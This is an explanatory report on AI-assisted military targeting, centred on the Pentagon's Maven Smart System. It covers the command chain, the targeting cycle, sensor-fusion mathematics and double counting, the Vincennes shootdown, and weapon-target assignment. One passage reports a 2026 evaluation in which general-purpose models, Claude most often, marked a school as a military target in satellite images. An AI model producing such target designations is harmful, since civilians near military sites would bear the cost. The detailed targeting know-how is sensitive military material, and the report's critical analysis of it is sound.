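# How AI-assisted sensing and targeting change the commander's role in joint and coalition operations

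## Who decides in a military strike, and what the software adds

AI-assisted targeting uses software to merge sensor data, mark possible targets and recommend ways of striking them, while a human commander still decides whether to strike. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform of this kind, which the software company Palantir largely built. Armed forces use such tools in joint operations, where two or more services of one country fight together, and in coalition operations, where the forces of several countries do so, each under its own law and government. Militaries added the software to a process that already had settled roles and checks, and its effect on the commander depends on which of these it speeds up.

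### Command, control and the staff

Command is the right to give orders, along with responsibility for the result. Control is the means of directing a force, such as the reports, maps, radio nets and screens through which a commander follows and steers events. A commander can delegate control and keep command. U.S. Air Force doctrine (2021) calls this "Centralized Command—Distributed Control—Decentralized Execution." One commander holds the authority to plan and direct the operation, and subordinates direct its parts and carry them out.

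A joint force commander leads a US joint operation, with component commanders for the air, land and sea forces below. They don't have time to search satellite images for targets, so a staff does this and proposes strikes to them. Intelligence officers find and describe targets, operations officers run the current fight, and the fires staff match targets to weapons ("fires" is the military word for attacks by artillery, missiles, aircraft and the like). A legal adviser checks each proposal against the law of war, agreements with host countries and the rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, sets out the adviser's role. Only the commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the authority, can order the strike.

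### A missile launcher, from detection to assessment

Take a truck that carries a ballistic missile. Before the war the staff knew that the enemy had such launchers, but nobody could know months ahead where one would be on a given night. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use mobile ballistic missiles as an example of a time-sensitive target: one that endangers friendly forces or offers a fleeting chance, and that matters enough for the commander to pull sensors and weapons off other work. Only the joint force commander can put a target in that class. Once a sensor picks up the launcher, the staff take it through the targeting cycle, which has six steps:

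1. Find. A drone, satellite or radar detects something that could be a launcher.
2. Fix. Analysts establish where it is and what it is. Positive identification, the finding that this object really is the launcher and not a fuel tanker, belongs here. Italy entered a formal reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016) to insist on that placement for targets that appear during operations, so the allies evidently did not all take it for granted.
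3. Track. Sensors keep following the object, and a numbered record, the track, holds what they report. If the launcher drives into a tunnel and a truck drives out, someone has to identify the truck afresh.
4. Target. The staff choose a weapon and an aim point, estimate the harm to civilians, get the legal adviser's view and put the proposal to the commander, who approves it, refuses it or asks for more.
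5. Engage. The order goes to a firing unit, which attacks. A bus pulling up beside the launcher at this point is a reason to call the strike off, whatever the commander approved ten minutes earlier.
6. Assess. Analysts study fresh images to judge whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it.

The civilian-harm estimate in the fourth step (officially the collateral damage estimate) is largely calculation. Van Hoofstat's seminar slides, *Targeting* (2017), show five levels of estimate. The distance examined shrinks from 500 metres at level 1 to 20 metres at level 4, and level 5 estimates casualties. One sample target is the headquarters of a force attacking civilians in Tripoli. It is marked "D:250, N:12", which appears to mean 250 expected casualties by day and 12 by night, and the slide permits an attack only at night. Software can calculate both figures, but no calculation can settle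 whether attacking the headquarters justifies twelve casualties. That is a question of proportionality, which the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* describes as whether the military advantage outweighs the civilian loss that planners anticipate.

Not every target arrives in such a hurry. A bridge or a permanent headquarters can go through deliberate targeting: analysts study it, the staff vet and validate it and enter it on a target list, and planners either schedule the strike or hold it ready on call. Dynamic targeting deals with whatever turns up in the current operating period, usually 24 hours. That includes targets the staff knew about but had not chosen for that period, as well as targets nobody expected. The launcher straddles the two, since the staff prepare for the type in advance and then hunt the individual vehicle at short notice. (US doctrine also has a longer planning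 process, the joint targeting cycle, with six phases of its own that start from the commander's objectives. The find-to-assess steps take place inside its fifth phase.)

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but acknowledge that a dynamic target may be attacked on less detailed information. The intelligence must still be sufficient to meet the operational and legal requirements, and someone with limited time has to judge what counts as sufficient.

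### Who may approve, and under what rules

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and against whom troops may use force. They cannot allow more than the law of war does, but a government can make them stricter. Rules for the launcher might allow an attack on sight in open desert but require a general's approval in a town. Commanders also keep a no-strike list. Objects can be listed for policy reasons as well as legal ones, so attacking a listed object is not always illegal, according to one of the national reservations to the NATO doctrine.

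Engagement authority is the right to order a strike on a given kind of target. A named commander holds it and may delegate it, and the level of command required depends on the target. The President or the Secretary of Defense decides on strikes against what US doctrine calls sensitive targets. A target can be sensitive because a strike is highly likely to harm civilians, could contaminate water, or would be near another country's border. A sensitive target can also be time-sensitive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a ballistic missile site whose civilian-harm estimate exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement.

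A strike on the same launcher may need approval at very different levels depending on where the launcher is parked, and the estimate helps determine which level. If the estimate is too low, the strike can go to an officer who lacks the authority to approve it.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system gathers data and recommends actions, and a person decides. An autonomous weapon, in the Pentagon definition reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's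 role, not on how advanced the technology is. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, arguably counts as autonomous under them.

The academic debate uses two phrases to describe human control over a weapon. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only after a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" can attack by itself under the supervision of a person who can stop it. The same machine can work either way. The US defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack, which Just Security classes as in the loop.

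Palantir says its Maven software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). That may well be accurate, but having a human "in the loop" only means that someone approves an attack before it happens. It doesn't establish how much that person knew or how long they had to think.

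The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". There is no agreed definition of "appropriate", and because the directive is about weapons, software that only proposes targets fits awkwardly under it. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that draw up courses of action (proposed plans that assign forces and weapons to a task). In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Autonomous weapons are on a separate organisational track, with a new four-star command due by October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

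### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven started in April 2017 under Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, to apply machine learning to drone video (Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives a short history). Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed far more than analysts could watch. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. The project was aimed at intelligence work until the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adapted the software to artillery fires in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the Pentagon's leaders with this change of direction.

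"Maven" now refers to a programme with several parts, including computer-vision models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform that combines the output of those models with other data. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed its installation from 179 data sources in 2024, a figure that CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* takes from Katrina Manson's book on the project. The feeds include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also lists troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains.

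The Maven Smart System shows the user a digital map, with yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the next steps in March 2026. He turned an object on the map into a detection in a workflow with a "left click, right click, left click", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The software then proposes courses of action. The user compares the available aircraft or other strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. Stanley said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

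Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let analysts question the data in ordinary language and ask for possible plans. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude has been used this way in Maven. Its future there is in doubt because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

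Most public knowledge of Maven comes from people with a reason to praise it. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and did not show the full scope of what Maven does. The published account of the demonstration covers the steps from detection to the choice of weapon but does not mention legal review or a civilian-harm estimate. They may have been left out because the demonstration was short, and their absence is not evidence that units skip those checks.

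The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands on 1 October, and the Coast Guard is also pursuing it, as *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in November. The user count includes work other than targeting, since Marines also file their routine situation reports through a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

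On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a formal programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Maven's contract ceiling had already risen from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Feinberg's memo, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), ties the system to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the US effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. CJADC2 is a concept that covers many programmes, and Maven may become the main one. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing a picture of the battlefield and a platform for commanding the battle are "two fundamentally different things", and that the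 new status could move Maven from the first to the second.

### More room for judgement, or less

Faster preparation could leave the commander more room for judgement, or less. The case for more is that staffs used to spend most of their time gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in an interview cited by CSIS that 97 percent of staff time went on getting the data together and 3 percent on analysis. If software gathers the data, people can spend longer checking whether a truck really is a launcher and who lives next to it. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement, but it has figures only for the speed and the smaller staff, not for the quality of judgement.

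A headquarters can also use the saved time to consider more targets. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds, faster than any single approver could weigh them.

The same software can give a commander more or less time to decide on each strike. Suppose a launcher stays put for 40 minutes. With the old methods, preparation takes 30 minutes, which leaves the commander ten. Software cuts preparation to five minutes, which leaves 35. But if the staff use it to bring the commander seven launchers in the same window, the commander has only five minutes for each, half the time available for one launcher before. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against "simply servicing a list of targets" in 2018, before the list could grow by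 the second.

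## How many sensors become one picture

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. Suppose a drone films the missile launcher, a satellite photographs it a few minutes later and a listening post picks up its radio signals. Ideally, the commander sees one symbol on the map instead of three. The software does this in five steps: it detects an object, classifies it, matches the new report to an existing track, merges the estimates and displays the result.

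Early mistakes tend to persist because later steps usually work from the output of earlier ones, not from the original image. Critics of military AI emphasize this problem. In an interview about the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, describes algorithms "chained together, each with their own pitfalls" and blames the combination for civilian casualties. Errors do carry forward this way, but we can't infer from that how often they produce a wrong target in practice.

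Aalok Mehta of CSIS calls Maven "essentially an overlay" that fuses its various feeds, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Strictly speaking, overlaying and fusing differ. An overlay puts the drone's and the satellite's detections on the same map and leaves a person to judge whether they show the same vehicle. With fusion, software makes that judgement and replaces the two marks with one if they match. Public descriptions of Maven don't explain how it divides the work between the two, so the field's standard methods are the best guide to how it may produce a symbol on the screen.

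### Detection and classification

Detection means deciding whether something is there. A radar registers an object when an echo stands out far enough from the background noise. An image-recognition model draws a box around any part of the picture that resembles the objects in its training data and attaches a confidence score. In both cases, someone has to set the threshold for reporting a detection. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more launchers but also mistakes more fuel tankers for launchers. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

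Classification means deciding what the object is, and it gets harder as the categories get finer. Maven's first working product went to the Middle East in December 2017 to process video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Within a week it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But a commander who has to know whether a vehicle carries a missile needs a finer category than "vehicle".

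The confidence score beside a box may not match the chance that the label is right. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes an experimental program that the US Air Force discussed in 2021. Engineers had trained it to find a single surface-to-air missile seen from an oblique angle. The Air Force then used it to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 percent of the time while showing 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson had expected the low accuracy and was more worried that the program was "confidently wrong".

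More varied training images would help, but photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle and in all weather are hard to get. HotHardware suggests using computer-generated images instead. In the meantime, a score of 90 percent is useful only if someone has checked it against known answers in similar conditions.

### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The most commonly cited accuracy figures for Maven are old. Nordot relays a Bloomberg report, from May 2024 or earlier, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Its training data leaned towards deserts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which would partly explain the drop.

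An earlier test compared software and analysts with the two working together. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting at the 18th Airborne Corps, described it in October 2021, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his numbers:

| Who did the identifying | Result |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 44 percent |
| Analysts alone | about 85 percent |
| Software telling analysts where to look | over 95 percent |

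The time fell from more than 320 minutes to about an hour. O'Callaghan said this was because an analyst no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery and could go straight to checking what the computer had found. His corps was then trying the method over a much larger area. Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* reports that the exercise covered some 7,200 square kilometres, with thousands of potential targets.

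A mediocre detector could plausibly make a good analyst better, because the software can keep discarding empty ground without a break and the analyst is good at rejecting false alarms. But the account of the test leaves out how many images it used, which objects people were looking for and how the team calculated the percentages. The magazine calls the 44 and 85 percent figures "precision", which in statistics means the share of flags that are right. If the term is used that way here, the figures don't show how many targets the software missed, and an analyst who looks only where the software points won't find those. O'Callaghan was also reporting on his own programme. The result supports using the software to suggest where analysts should look, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a fielded system is wrong.

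Newer official figures are hard to find. In May 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, was inviting companies to put their computer-vision models through a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). The older claims lacked a formal check of this kind. But the announcement gives no accuracy results, so an outsider can't tell how good a model must be to pass.

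### A 2026 test of general-purpose models

The most recent public test, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), examined general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, rather than specialised detectors such as Maven's. Vals AI, an American evaluation company, gave the models real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military complex. The images dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall between the school and the complex, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

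The researchers asked each model to mark military targets with coordinates or boxes, and in some runs limited it to three. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline. When they presented the images as real, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, at least double the rate of any other company's model, and OpenAI's three models never marked it, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

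A spread from 0 to 69 percent on the same photographs suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. It does not rank the models by accuracy, because a model that marked nothing at all would also have left the school alone, and Vals AI states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports Anthropic's reply that the test measures image recognition and not competence in any real military operation. The reply is fair, but the rest of the picture depends on image recognition. The larger limitation is that one site can't yield a general error rate.

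Giving a model more images of the same place does not reliably improve its answers. *Satellites are speaking a visual language that today’s AI doesn’t quite get*, an article from the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI, describes a benchmark that included older models such as GPT-4o. Using several images taken over time improved results slightly on some tasks, but made them worse about equally often. The models also had trouble drawing a tight box around a small object, so they could label it correctly but locate it poorly.

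### Matching reports to tracks

Once the software has a labelled detection, it must determine whether the object is new or one it already tracks. It first predicts where each tracked object should be by now. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so the software moves the old position forward before comparing it with the new report. It then compares the gap between the two positions with the likely error in each.

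Suppose the predicted position and the new report each have a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 metres in a given direction. If the errors are independent, the typical gap between the two positions for the same truck is √(100² + 100²), or about 141 metres. A common rule is to accept a match if the gap is no more than some multiple of that figure. With a multiple of two, the limit is 283 metres, so the software would attach a report 250 metres away to the existing track and open a new track for one 300 metres away.

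The system can merge two trucks into one track if the limit is generous, or split one truck into two tracks if it is strict. Tracks may also swap when vehicles pass close to each other, moving the label "launcher" to the fuel tanker. More sensors can settle some of these cases, for instance when a radio signal comes from only one of the trucks, but they also add reports that can end up on the wrong track.

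This happened, with terrible results, aboard the US cruiser *Vincennes* on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight, took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport. The US Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed what followed from the ship's recorded data and the crew's testimony. The *Vincennes* had the airliner as track 4474, and another US warship, the *Sides*, had it as 4131. The data link between the ships correctly merged the two tracks and kept the number 4131, but this changed the aircraft's number during an emergency that lasted about seven minutes.

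Later reconstructions hold that the number 4474 then went to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending, and that the captain used this old number when he asked about the airliner. If so, the information he got was correct but described the Navy aircraft. Fogarty's investigation found that crew members had reported the airliner as descending while the recorded data showed it climbing. It did not base its explanation on the reused number, and pointed instead to stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected.

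The investigation described a second mismatch. A crewman reported a military identification signal from the airliner, which was sending a civilian one. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. He thus attached a genuine signal to the wrong track, and his report helped convince the crew that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

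### Merging two positions

If two reports do belong to the same object, the software can combine them into a better estimate than either. The standard method weights each report by the inverse of its variance, so the more precise report counts for more. For positions x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the merged position x and its error σ are:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

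If each sensor has an error of 100 metres, the second line gives 1/10,000 + 1/10,000 = 1/5,000, so the merged error is √5,000, or about 71 metres. If the second sensor had an error of 50 metres instead, its report would get four times the weight of the first sensor's, and the merged error would be about 45 metres.

Averaging improves the estimate when the sensors' errors are independent, because they tend to cancel. For example, one sensor may place the launcher too far east and the other too far west, so the average is nearer the truth. If both reports come from the same drone, they have the same error and averaging them changes nothing. The error is still 100 metres, but software that applies the formula will calculate 71 metres for two copies of the report, 50 metres for four copies and 20 metres for 25 copies.

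Between these extremes, merging two equally accurate reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ gives an error of σ√((1 + ρ)/2), or 87 metres when ρ is 0.5. Partial correlation is probably the more common problem, since two different drones may correct their positions with the same faulty elevation map.

A large organisation can easily duplicate reports. For example, a drone crew reports a launcher to its brigade and to the air headquarters, and both pass the report on. The joint system receives two messages with different senders and times, and perhaps different wording, which may not show that both came from one camera. Treating them as separate evidence is double counting. The number of feeds into Maven therefore does not measure how many independent observations exist of any one truck.

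Double counting also interferes with the matching step. Suppose 25 copies of one report have brought the calculated error of a track down to 20 metres, and a second sensor with an error of 100 metres reports the launcher 250 metres away. The software expects a typical gap of only 102 metres, and the new report is more than twice that far from the track, which is beyond the limit for a match. The software therefore puts a second launcher on the map and doesn't use the one report that could have corrected the first launcher's position. If the track had carried its correct error of 100 metres, the software would have accepted the match.

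### Covariance intersection

The clean solution is to tag every report with its origin and discard copies before merging. When the tags are missing, covariance intersection is a cautious alternative. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced it in 1997 for cases where nobody knows how much two estimates depend on each other.

The method keeps the idea of weighting but makes the weights add up to one. In two dimensions each estimate has a covariance matrix, P, which describes how large the error is in each direction and how the directions are linked. The combined estimate is:

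P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

The software picks ω, a number between 0 and 1, to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. The ordinary rule would add P₁⁻¹ and P₂⁻¹ at full weight, which treats all the information in the second report as new. Here, raising the weight on one estimate lowers the weight on the other. Two reports with equal errors of 100 metres in every direction therefore give a merged error of 100 metres, where the ordinary rule would give 71. Merging 25 copies of the same report also gives 100 metres.

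Covariance intersection can still reduce the overall position error when the sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one sensor has an error of 20 metres north to south and 100 metres east to west, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives an error of about 28 metres in both directions. The ordinary rule gives about 20 metres, which is right only if the sensors' errors are independent.

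So the method loses precision when the sensors are independent, which matters to a staff that needs a tight position for a small weapon. In return, it guarantees that the combined error is not understated, however the two reports are related. The guarantee holds only if the error given for each sensor was not itself understated. It also does not cover a report that the software has attached to the wrong truck.

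### An illustration: 100 launchers among 10,000 objects

Double counting does more harm when identifying objects than when locating them, because real targets are rare. In an invented example, a region contains 10,000 objects, 100 of them launchers. A detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other objects.

The detector flags 90 of the 100 launchers and 198 of the 9,900 other objects, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Only 90 of its 288 flags, or about 31 percent, are right. Most are wrong despite the low false-alarm rate because there are 99 other objects for every launcher.

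A second sensor of equal quality now checks the flagged objects, and its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. It confirms 81 of the 90 launchers but only about 4 of the 198 false alarms, so an object that both sensors flag is a launcher about 95 percent of the time. Requiring both sensors to agree also raises the number of missed launchers from 10 to 19.

If the second "sensor" only copies the first report, it confirms every flag, including all 198 false alarms, and the true probability that a flagged object is a launcher stays at 31 percent. Software that treats the copy as independent evidence will still calculate 95 percent. A flag is 45 times as likely for a launcher as for anything else (90 percent against 2 percent), so the software multiplies the odds by 45 for each report. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, it calculates a probability of 31 percent after the first report and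 95 percent after the second.

| Second report | Launchers confirmed | Other objects confirmed | True share of launchers | Figure on a screen that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 (first sensor only) | 198 | 31% | 31% |
| Independent sensor | 81 | about 4 | 95% | 95% |
| Partly dependent sensor | 81 | about 59 | 58% | 95% |
| Copy of the first | 90 | 198 | 31% | 95% |

The partly dependent row shows a hypothetical case in which the second sensor also misidentifies 30 percent of the objects that the first misidentified. A painted wooden decoy could fool two cameras. A radar that penetrates the paint would be more useful as the second sensor than a sharper camera, and an intercepted radio message might be better still.

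The same reasoning applies to people. An analyst who checks the software's flag on the same photograph has knowledge the software lacks, but is limited by the same blur, shadow and image date. The analyst's check therefore adds more than a copy of the software's report would, but less than an independent sensor would. O'Callaghan's figure of over 95 percent shows how useful such a check was in his test, but it can't be multiplied by the software's own score as if the two were independent, because both judgments rest on the same image.

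### What the display hides

The commander sees the result of this process as a symbol on a map. The symbol has to be simple because nobody can follow hundreds of objects with all their reports attached. But a simple display can leave out information the crew needs. On the *Vincennes*, the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read successive altitudes from a smaller display and compare them during a fight.

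A symbol can look current when the information behind it is not. At 60 kilometres an hour, a launcher in a 20-minute-old satellite image could be 20 kilometres away. A building's use can also change. Bloomberg reported that outdated imagery was among the causes of the 2026 strike on the Minab school. The school had stood inside the neighbouring military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The time on a screen may be when the software last updated the record rather than when a sensor last observed the object. For a target that can move or change hands, the commander needs the time of the last observation.

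The source of each report matters because the software could count the same evidence twice. Three reports might come from a camera, a radar and an intercepted call, or from one drone video that arrived by three routes. Secrecy makes this harder to check, since an intelligence service may share a finding without revealing how it got it. The service could still say whether the finding relies on the same sensor as another report, which would be enough to stop the software from counting it twice.

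Uncertainty is easily lost when sensor data are combined into one picture. The software may record a position error of 100 metres and a 58 percent chance that the object is a launcher, while the map shows a sharp box in one place. A circle with a 100-metre radius covers about 31,000 square metres, which may contain only the launcher in open desert but can contain dozens of homes in a dense town. The civilian-harm estimate starts from the chosen aim point, so an error in position carries over into the expected number of casualties.

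Designers can fade old symbols, draw the area of error and list the original sensors behind each track, but these features help only if people have time to look at them. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that the work before a strike now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding, according to GZERO Media (2026), though this is her judgement rather than a measurement. An officer needs perhaps a minute or two to open the record behind a symbol and find that its three reports came from one drone. Without opening it, the officer can't tell that symbol from one based on three separate sensors.

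## How software turns detections into strike options

Once the missile launcher is a symbol on the map, someone has to propose it as a target, which the military calls nomination. The staff then rank the nominated targets and match weapons to the ones they want to hit. Software can help at each stage, and a system such as Maven also proposes which weapon to use on each target, so the commander receives finished options.

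Ranking starts from how much each target matters and how long it will stay within reach. An object has to be positively identified before it is ranked, and a high value can't make up for the lack of identification. In the example with 10,000 objects, a flagged object had a 31 percent chance of being a launcher. If the software multiplied value by that chance, the object would count for about a third of a launcher. This is a sensible way to decide where a drone should look next but a bad way to decide what to bomb, because in the other 69 percent of cases the object is something else, perhaps a fuel tanker with a driver.

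### Weapon matching as an assignment problem

Operations research, the mathematics of allocating scarce resources, has a standard version of this task called the weapon-target assignment problem. Each target has a value, and each pairing of a weapon with a target has a probability of success. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, writes the aim as making this total as large as possible:

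Σᵢ aᵢ × (1 − Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the value of target i, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type j destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of type j weapons fired at it. The product Πⱼ is the chance that the target survives all the weapons fired at it, assuming their effects are independent. The bracket is therefore the chance that the target is destroyed, and the total is the expected value destroyed. Norkin is mainly interested in defending infrastructure against air attack, but an attacker can use the same formula.

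The software can choose only among pairings that the force can carry out. It can't assign more weapons of any type than are available. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) accounts for range by setting the probability of success to zero when a target is out of reach. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) accounts for the time a launch site needs between shots. The software can also rule out aircraft that wouldn't have enough fuel to return, and pairings whose estimated civilian harm exceeds a set limit.

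A program can match weapons to targets in a small case by trying every combination. But with 20 different weapons and 50 targets, where each weapon can go to any target or stay unused, there are about 10³⁴ combinations, too many to try. Mammadov and colleagues note that this assignment problem is NP-complete, so no known method guarantees the best answer quickly in every large case. Many programs therefore take shortcuts, such as giving each weapon in turn to the target where it adds the most value. The resulting plans can be very good, but a plan labeled "best" on a screen may only be the best one the program found.

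### Two weapons and three targets

Suppose a commander has one ground-launched missile and one aircraft carrying one bomb. The possible targets are the launcher, an air-defence radar and a headquarters. The missile takes longer to arrive, so the launcher may have moved by then. The missile also has a large warhead, which would cause more civilian harm at the headquarters than the limit allows. The numbers in this example are invented.

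| | Launcher | Radar | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value set by the staff | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Aircraft's chance of success | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Missile's chance of success | 40% | 80% | not allowed |

The best plan sends the aircraft to the launcher (0.7 × 10 = 7) and the missile to the radar (0.8 × 6 = 4.8), for a total of 11.8. Now suppose someone raises the headquarters' value from 8 to 9 and changes nothing else.

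| Plan | Headquarters worth 8 | Headquarters worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft to launcher, missile to radar | **11.8** | 11.8 |
| Aircraft to headquarters, missile to radar | 11.2 | **12.0** |
| Aircraft to headquarters, missile to launcher | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| Both to launcher | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Aircraft to radar, missile to launcher | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Both to radar | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The top recommendation now leaves out the launcher, although the launcher still has the highest value of the three targets. The two leading plans are only 0.2 apart, and the original plan would rank first again if the aircraft's chance against the launcher were 73 percent instead of 70. Because the launcher may drive off, nobody knows that chance to within three percentage points. The plans are practically tied, but a ranked list still places one above the other.

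Mammadov and colleagues treat the weight as an input that represents a target's strategic importance. In US doctrine, priorities come from the commander's objectives, but commanders usually give these in words. An order such as "Launchers first, then headquarters, then radars" fits both columns of the table, since 10 is more than either 8 or 9. Which plan comes first therefore depends on the weights chosen by the person who turned the order into numbers. That person may have been a staff officer or a contractor's engineer working months earlier.

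Other settings can matter just as much, such as the minimum probability of success that Norkin requires for targets a force must be almost certain to hit. If the staff required 80 percent for the launcher, the only plan left would send both weapons there (1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 82 percent), however highly it valued the headquarters.

The civilian-harm limit has an even larger effect. If the rules allowed the missile strike on the headquarters, and it had a 90 percent chance of success, the best total with the original weights would rise from 11.8 to 14.2. A limit also treats a plan that would probably kill no civilians the same as one just below the limit. The software could instead subtract points for each expected civilian death, but then a valuable enough target would outweigh any number of deaths.

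### Why the basic formula never holds fire

In the basic formula, an extra weapon can never lower the total, so firing nothing scores zero and comes last. Norkin also gives a version that subtracts the cost of the weapons. Firing the missile at the radar gains 4.8 points, so if the missile costs 5, the software keeps it in reserve. But this version counts only the cost of the missile. It ignores that the staff might learn more by following the launcher back to its depot, or that a strike might widen the war, unless someone assigns numbers to those possibilities.

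Waiting can also save weapons. Two bombs dropped together, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying the target, destroy it 91 percent of the time. A force can get the same 91 percent by dropping one bomb, checking the result and dropping the second only if the first fails, which uses 1.3 bombs on average. Researchers call this shoot-look-shoot. It gives the commander a second decision, but it works only if the target stays put and a sensor is free to look.

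### The DASH 2 experiment

Some of the best public evidence on the quality of machine-made options comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. In DASH 2, that summer, six companies and one military team built tools to find the best available weapon for an identified target, a task the Air Force calls "match effectors." The developers first watched battle management crews do this without software. They had two weeks to build their tools, and in the final demonstrations crews with the tools competed against crews without them.

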